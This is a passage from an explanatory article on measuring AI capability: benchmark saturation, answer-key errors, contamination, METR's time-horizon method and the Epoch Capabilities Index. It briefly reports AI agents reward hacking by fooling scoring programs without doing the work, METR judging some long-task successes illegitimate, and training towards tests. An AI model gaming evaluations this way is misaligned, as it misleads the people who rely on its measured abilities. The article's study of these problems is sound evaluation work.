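A question that a system gets right half the time therefore gives as much information about the system's ability as about 25 questions that it gets right 99% of the time. This is why test makers write harder questions rather than more of the same kind.

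An exam measures ability less precisely near the top of its scale, even though the score's error bars shrink. On 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points at a 50% success rate to 1 point at 99%, but the same small change in ability moves the score 25 times as far at 50% as it does at 99%.

The formula is symmetric, so a 1% success rate is as uninformative as a 99% one. When every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the scores showed that all of them were far from human performance but gave little evidence of which was closest. An exam separates systems well only while their scores fall between those extremes, and for ARC-AGI-3 that period has been very short.

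### Wrong answers in the answer key

As systems improve, mistakes in an exam's answer key account for a larger share of their lost marks. If an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them, a system that can solve half the questions makes about 485 real mistakes on the 970 sound ones, and the 30 bad questions hardly matter. At 90%, it makes 97 real mistakes. At 99%, it makes about 10, so three quarters of its lost marks come from errors in the key.

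The best honest score on that exam is 97%. A system can score higher only by repeating the examiners' mistakes, either by luck or because it has seen the answer key. MMLU has a similar problem. Lee says about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise.

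Keeping only the questions that models fail makes the problem worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models used for filtering can solve 80% of the others. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the remaining questions would have a wrong answer in the key. Careful review after filtering is therefore essential, and it becomes more important as models improve.

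In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI research agent to look for evidence about each answer and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which lasted milliseconds each, and theory predicts that the element would be a solid rather than a gas.

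FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, under which reviewers didn't have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers later ran their own review and found lower rates, with experts disagreeing with about 15% of the public answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Experts can be wrong too, so their disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. But if 15% of the answers are wrong, the exam would stop separating honest systems well below 100%, and at a score of 85% there might be no questions left that AI can't answer.

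The filter also handicaps the models used to build the exam. Suppose two models each know the answers to an independent random half of a large pool of questions. If the examiners keep only the questions that the first model misses, it scores 0% on the finished exam and the second scores 50%. A new version of the first model that knew a different random half would also score 50%, with no gain in ability. Real models tend to know and miss similar things, so the effect is smaller. Using models from several companies, as Humanity's Last Exam did, spreads the handicap but still favours any model that wasn't part of the filter. Some of the early rise in scores on such an exam is therefore probably an artefact of the filter. ARC-AGI-3 is less exposed to this bias because its makers set the difficulty by testing people.

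### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and recorded 14 properties that might affect saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another.

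To measure this, the study takes the scores of the top five models. It subtracts the fifth score from the first and divides by the standard error of that difference, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five are tied, which makes R 0, and close to 0 when they are far apart compared with the noise. In the study, an index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

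These results depend heavily on how the study calculates standard error. The calculation normally uses the number of questions, but the study uses the square root of that number so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. If a benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%, the study's formula treats it as having 50 questions and gives an index of about 0.77, or high saturation. With the full 2,500, the index would be about 0.000002. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, and the comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more reliable.

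The index also doesn't account for whether scores are near the top. Five models tied at 2% would get the same maximum value as five tied at 95%. The study calls a tie at low scores stagnation and notes that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The difference matters when measuring peak ability because a stagnant benchmark may become useful again when better models arrive, as ARC-AGI-3 did.

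Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 55% of those more than five years old compared with 43% of those released within the previous two years, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the formula for saturation works. Benchmarks made by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study gives ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that had lasted, but by March 2026 The Decoder was describing its first two versions as effectively saturated, so expert work seems only to delay saturation.

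Neither hiding the test data nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference to how long a benchmark could separate the leading models. The finding about hidden data is surprising but weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A private test could also saturate as fast as a public one and still give more trustworthy scores before it does.

### Contamination and training towards the test

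Contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. Suppose a model can solve 40% of an exam without having seen it, and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the exam. It will score 46%, and the score alone doesn't show that the extra 6 points came from memorisation. Large models learn from huge collections of web pages, so a public test can end up in the training data unintentionally.

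Keeping questions private is the obvious defence, but testing a commercial model normally means sending them to its maker's computers. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has separate semi-private and private games, and competition entries on the private ones must run offline. FrontierMath had a different problem, because OpenAI paid for the original questions and received most of them with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after the first results had drawn wide attention. OpenAI agreed not to train on the questions, and Epoch AI holds back the solutions to about 50 of them to check whether a model does worse on those.

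A company can also train a model towards a test without seeing the questions, by giving the model a lot of practice on similar ones. Epoch AI describes an extreme version, "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high benchmark scores even though their models lag at the abilities those benchmarks are meant to test. The model did solve the questions, but the score loses construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

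ARC-AGI has shown signs of this. Its puzzles are stored as grids of digits, and the colours are only a convention for displaying them. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, reports that models used the correct colours for the digits even though nobody had mentioned colours. They must have learned the convention from ARC material in their training data. The test was meant to be novel, but its format was no longer new to these models. This doesn't prove that they had memorised any solutions.

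A single benchmark can also produce both misleading failures and misleading successes. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, and that success increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects the problems came from.

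### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, accepts nearly all of these criticisms. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he agrees that benchmarks encourage gaming, narrow research goals and distort the picture of what models can do, especially in comparison with people. Under statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field advanced by using them even though they shouldn't have worked.

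His explanation is that the models' rankings were reliable even when their scores weren't. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the dominant image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted its accuracy on other datasets, even similar ones, but the order of the models usually stayed the same. Researchers tested this by training the important ImageNet models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

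This is good evidence that researchers can use a benchmark to tell which of two methods is better. It is much weaker evidence of how hard a task AI can do, which depends on the scores themselves. It also comes from a time when every model learned from the same training set. Hardt says that this no longer holds for language models, where a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test, so that differences in preparation matter less. Outsiders can do that with open models, but they would need the companies' help to do it with the most capable commercial ones.

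He sees another weakness in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking can depend on things that should be irrelevant, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first.

Hardt's last concern is what happens when models become better than the people who evaluate them. Other models could do the marking, but they tend to favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for some of that bias by comparing a model's marks with a small number of answers that people have verified. He reports that when the model being tested is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of verified answers would. In that case, if experts can verify 50 answers to extremely hard questions, adding a machine marker is at most as useful as having 100 verified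 answers.

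## Measuring ability by how long the task takes a person

An exam can no longer measure improvement in the best AI systems once they get nearly everything right. Scoring each task by how long it takes a skilled person delays this problem, because the same unit covers work that takes seconds, days or years. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, based its time horizon measure on this idea. A system's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%.

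METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and explained why it uses time. Agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps on their own, often had the skills for each step but struggled to string the steps together, and tasks that take people longer usually have more steps. The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether a model would complete it. The models of early 2025 completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

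### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest in the suite that METR used until late 2026 take up to 30 hours.

It then pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

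Next, the agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, in which the agent fools the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores of any they find.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

This is the logistic curve from the first section. The task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length t, and the system's ability is the logarithm of h. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of similar ones gets less weight, so 16 variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated problems.

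Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the system has any chosen success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, records that METR put GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the formula gives 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.815. The two times determine the rest of the curve.

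| Task length for a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. It still has about a one in four chance on a full day's task, but someone who needs 99% reliability would have to keep to tasks of half a minute. The half-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

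### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take to do the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. Many people read the figure as the length of time an AI can work before it breaks down, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a whole program in one go.

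Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR uses "long task" to mean work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who followed the earlier ones.

A system with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but its odds on individual tasks can vary widely. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

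The difference matters to anyone who plans to let the agent try again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Given METR's split into thirds, GPT-5 would succeed on at most about two thirds of the tasks, however many similar attempts it made. Other systems show the same pattern. Across every pairing of an AI with a task in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success probabilities given by the fitted curve, only about 60% would have been. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks a system can do, and much less about whether its result on a given task will change from one attempt to the next.

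An AI with an eight-hour horizon also can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. The people METR timed were new to each project, like a freelancer or a new hire, and people who already knew the code would often have been faster. The tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds much shorter horizons in the daily work of OpenAI and Google.

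### The tasks run out

In its first results, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR needed longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

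The new suite, known as TH1.1, changed the estimates for models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | Confidence interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
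| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The older model's estimate went down and the newer models' estimates went up, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. Because the two rates describe different collections of tasks, and METR had no strict rule for choosing them, nobody can say which rate is the true one.

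The larger suite soon stopped giving precise estimates for the best models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and that she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

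The interval was this wide because a fitted curve needs failures as well as successes. If a system fails most of the 20-hour tasks and passes most of the 5-hour ones, its horizon must be somewhere in between. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little data to constrain the upper end of the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR staff, including David Rein, warned against relying on the figure because it was so noisy.

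In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16hrs" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged in its risk report that month that at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks of eight hours or more were illegitimate. There are so few long tasks that wrongly crediting a handful could move the horizon by hours.

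### How much the choice of curve matters

By March 2026 METR had found a mistake in its fitting procedure. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then examined the other assumptions in a research note for METR, mostly using Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

One of Barry's tests shows how strangely the method can behave near its limit. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved.

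The reason is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where there were few data points to constrain it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the careless failures, the curve could be steep. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect from better results, nearly doubling to more than two hours.

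Barry tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The method that best predicted results on task families excluded from the fit was one of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, made a bigger difference, reducing the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to a little over 7. Contamination could explain this, though Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The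 new model seems to have been unusually good at that kind of work, but much of its estimated horizon still depends on only five problems.

Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, so some of the "20-hour" tasks were probably shorter. To gauge the effect, he added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This reduced the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though he couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

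Nearly all these variations give estimates within METR's published intervals. Barry thinks the choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks and the fact that the time a task takes a person is a very imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published a new task suite, TH2, to address the shortage of hard tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. It reports that models did worse than people on the open-ended work when it required judgement.

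The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have time horizons of about a working week, and those horizons double about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at METR's original doubling time of seven months.

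Longer tasks solve the problem of the missing failures but make it harder to measure how long people take. If four people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has paid for 160 hours of skilled work to get one point on the horizontal axis, and some of those people will fail. As tasks get longer, the scale depends more on estimates and less on measured times. Barry's work on TH1.1 suggests these estimates are noisier than a single timed attempt.

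The update also includes a composite measure that METR calls MCI, which has its own statistical model. A composite can in principle use tasks that nobody has timed, but its score can't be read as hours of a person's work.

### Is every doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. This scale makes sense as a measure of ability only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes.

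Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used an item response model, which estimates the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the scores. They related each task's difficulty to its human time with a curve that could bend but not go down.

In METR's suite, the curve relating a task's difficulty for an AI to the time it takes a person was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical 2-minute one. An AI with a 3-minute horizon therefore needs only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes, but a much larger one to get from there to 5 hours.

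There is good evidence that the bend is real. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their best estimates beat METR's formula with a common slope on all 12 accuracy measures they had chosen. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest AIs.

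So the correction changes the history more than the recent record. It could still matter for TH2, because the straight part of the line may not continue past 30 hours. Suppose the line is flat again between one working day and one working week. A model that had just mastered day-long tasks would soon master week-long ones too, and its horizon would grow fivefold with little gain in ability. If the line became steeper instead, a large gain in ability might barely lengthen the horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months could therefore reflect either faster improvement or a flat stretch, and telling them apart requires checking how difficulty rises with human time among the new tasks.

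Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the ability numbers from their own model to fit METR's chart, without converting them into time. Coincidentally, the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than that of their own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how abilities have grown, even in the range where its minutes are wrong. The match also means that what looks like exponential growth in hours is close to steady growth in this kind of ability. Deciding which of the two is the speed of progress would require an interval scale, which we don't have.

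### The doubling time and the hours

METR treats the length of each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November, reanalysed the same data and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

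The two results are consistent. If the average expert took twice as long as METR's professionals on every task, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would become 2, 4 and 8. Each of METR's figures would be too low by a factor of two, but the number of doublings would be the same.

Only an error that grows with the length of the task can change the trend. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. If the one-hour tasks are labelled correctly but those labelled 16 hours would take an ordinary expert 32, a system that went from the first to the second in 16 months would have doubled its horizon five times rather than four. The true doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4.

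Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which is reasonable because a person who gave up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that. Barry's correction for noisy task lengths lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about as much. Nobody has yet applied both corrections together, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high, too low or about right. For now, they are safer for comparing models than for estimating how many hours of work a model can do.

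### Horizons in other domains

A horizon in software measures peak ability in one field. Measuring horizons in several fields gives some evidence about breadth, and the results are easy to compare because they are all expressed as the time a task takes a person.

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared horizons across domains for METR in July 2025, largely using existing benchmarks and rough estimates of how long people would need. Horizons for mathematics contests and science questions were roughly similar to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon lengths are well out of date, but the differences between them show how unevenly AI systems can perform even among tasks done at a desk. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

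Kwa and Cheng found roughly exponential growth in most domains, so a gap between two domains can be expressed as a delay. Horizons for screen-based computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the delay and the ratio will stay the same.

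This method depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty, and in some domains it isn't. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to whether the AI succeeded. That may be because a longer video takes longer to watch without making the question harder. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the relationship is that weak, the fitted curve still crosses 50% at some task length, but a system that doubles its horizon may have improved very little.

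This makes the method least reliable for the wide range of work that a measure of breadth has to cover. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks in these domains may still share a common scale of difficulty, and suggest that in robotics the best label for that scale may be something other than human time.

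## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

When the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty, researchers can estimate difficulty from models' benchmark scores instead. In 2025, Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and estimated from those alone how capable each model was and how hard each benchmark was. Epoch AI now runs the same kind of calculation on regularly updated data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

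With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 6,802 possible pairings, and about four fifths of them had no score. Many of these scores are missing because they would reveal little. A model from 2019 would score zero on FrontierMath, and a much stronger model would get everything right on a 2019 test. The method still has to compare the 2019 model with the stronger one.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

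Suppose model X took only test P and scored 73%, while model Y took only test Q and also scored 73%. Those two scores alone can't show which model is better. If a third model took both tests and scored 50% on P and 27% on Q, then Q seems to be the harder test, and Y the more capable model.

The logistic curve turns this into a number. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 73% is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 10 points below it. The third model's capability equals P's difficulty and is 10 points below Q's, so Q is 10 points harder than P. X is 10 points above P and Y is 10 points above Q, so Y is 10 points ahead of X.

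If only one model took both tests, it is weak evidence of how they compare, because it might just be unusually good at one of them. Each test's slope, meaning how steeply scores rise with capability, also has to be estimated from the data, so a reliable comparison needs many models that took overlapping sets of tests.

Epoch AI uses the logistic formula from the first section, treating a model's ECI as its ability. It estimates every model's ECI and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or the computing power used in training, so any steady rise in scores over time comes from the test results.

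The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A linear conversion then gives every other model's score. In the original paper's units, the first GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The gap between GPT-4 and Sonnet was a quarter of the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5, which would put GPT-4 at 125.

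Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method that starts with almost no assumptions about how capable the models are, then calculates how plausible each combination of values is given the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The two anchor models have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their values. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

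Epoch AI calculates an ECI for a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. If a model qualifies, all its scores count, including any near 0% or 100%.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the first ARC-AGI test has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below that difficulty, so its expected score on WeirdML is 1 / (1 + e^(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%. The same formula with ARC-AGI's slope gives 24%.

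| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(Epoch AI itself gives 25% for the ARC-AGI score at 140, presumably because it used a less rounded slope.)

The same 10-point improvement raises the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 48. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models close to its difficulty, but it stops being useful sooner. Spreading the same number of questions over more levels of difficulty makes a test last longer, but it leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

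### Weighted averages

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, is a simpler kind of composite. The company chooses a set of tests and takes a weighted average of each model's scores. The weights reflect a human judgement about what matters, which readers can openly dispute. In the ECI, each benchmark's influence is derived statistically. Epoch AI says that the benchmarks with the most signal get more weight, and that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability.

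The two methods also treat the same gain differently. If one model goes from 50% to 56% on a test and another goes from 90% to 96%, both gains add equally to an average. On a logistic scale with a slope of 0.1, the first gain is worth about 2.4 points and the second about 9.8, because the second model has eliminated more than half of its remaining errors. The logistic scale seems fairer if the last few questions are really hard, but if their answer key is faulty, it gives a lot of credit for matching wrong answers.

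An average requires every model to take every test, and it drops when the compilers replace an easy test with a hard one, so it is poorly suited to comparing models several years apart. It works well for current models, because one organisation can run them all under the same conditions and record the cost too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's model at 53 points on 30 September, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, at 60% of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's gains to stronger work as an agent and fewer hallucinations (confident false answers).

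Three weeks later, the ECI ranked the same two models in a different order. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. Newer models have since taken the lead on the Intelligence Index. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

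### Whether stitching escapes saturation

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recommends the ECI for studying trends because it doesn't saturate like many individual benchmarks. The ECI formula has no maximum score, but its estimates depend on the underlying benchmarks, which do saturate.

A benchmark can't measure the capability of a model for which every question is too hard or too easy, and its estimates get less precise towards either end of its range. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about random scatter, the estimate of a model's capability is five times as uncertain at a score of 99% as at 50%.

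A rough calculation from 2026 using Epoch AI's public code shows the effect on a real benchmark. A model scoring 50% on FrontierMath's fourth tier had an estimated ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while one scoring 95% had an estimated ECI of 176, give or take 4. The calculation assumed the same scatter at every score, which exaggerates the effect near the top.

Using many benchmarks reduces the uncertainty, but benchmarks on which a model scores close to 100% don't help much. About five independent benchmarks at 95% reduce the uncertainty as much as one at 50%, if they are otherwise alike. The rule for including models sets a firmer limit, because a model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no ECI, however capable it was.

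New, harder tests fix this only after a delay. When almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues expected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Better results eventually correct the estimate. Because Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, the correction can also slightly change the scores of old models that nobody has retested.

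Stitching benchmarks together makes it possible to compare models across years, even when no single test lasted that long. It can't measure the best models precisely unless researchers keep releasing hard benchmarks and enough models have scores on both the old and new ones.

### The dispute over faster progress

Ho and colleagues wanted an index that could reveal a sudden speed-up in AI progress, such as might happen if AI systems took over AI research. In their simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulated data had a single sharp break, which made the change easier to detect.

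Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the real data in April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The current argument is about a second speed-up, this one at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, is one of the main pieces of public evidence. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect those benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable.

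To measure a speed-up, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.9 between the period since October 2025 and the 19 months before it. If the index is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other reasonable analyses of the same subject give quite different ratios.

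| Analysis | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |

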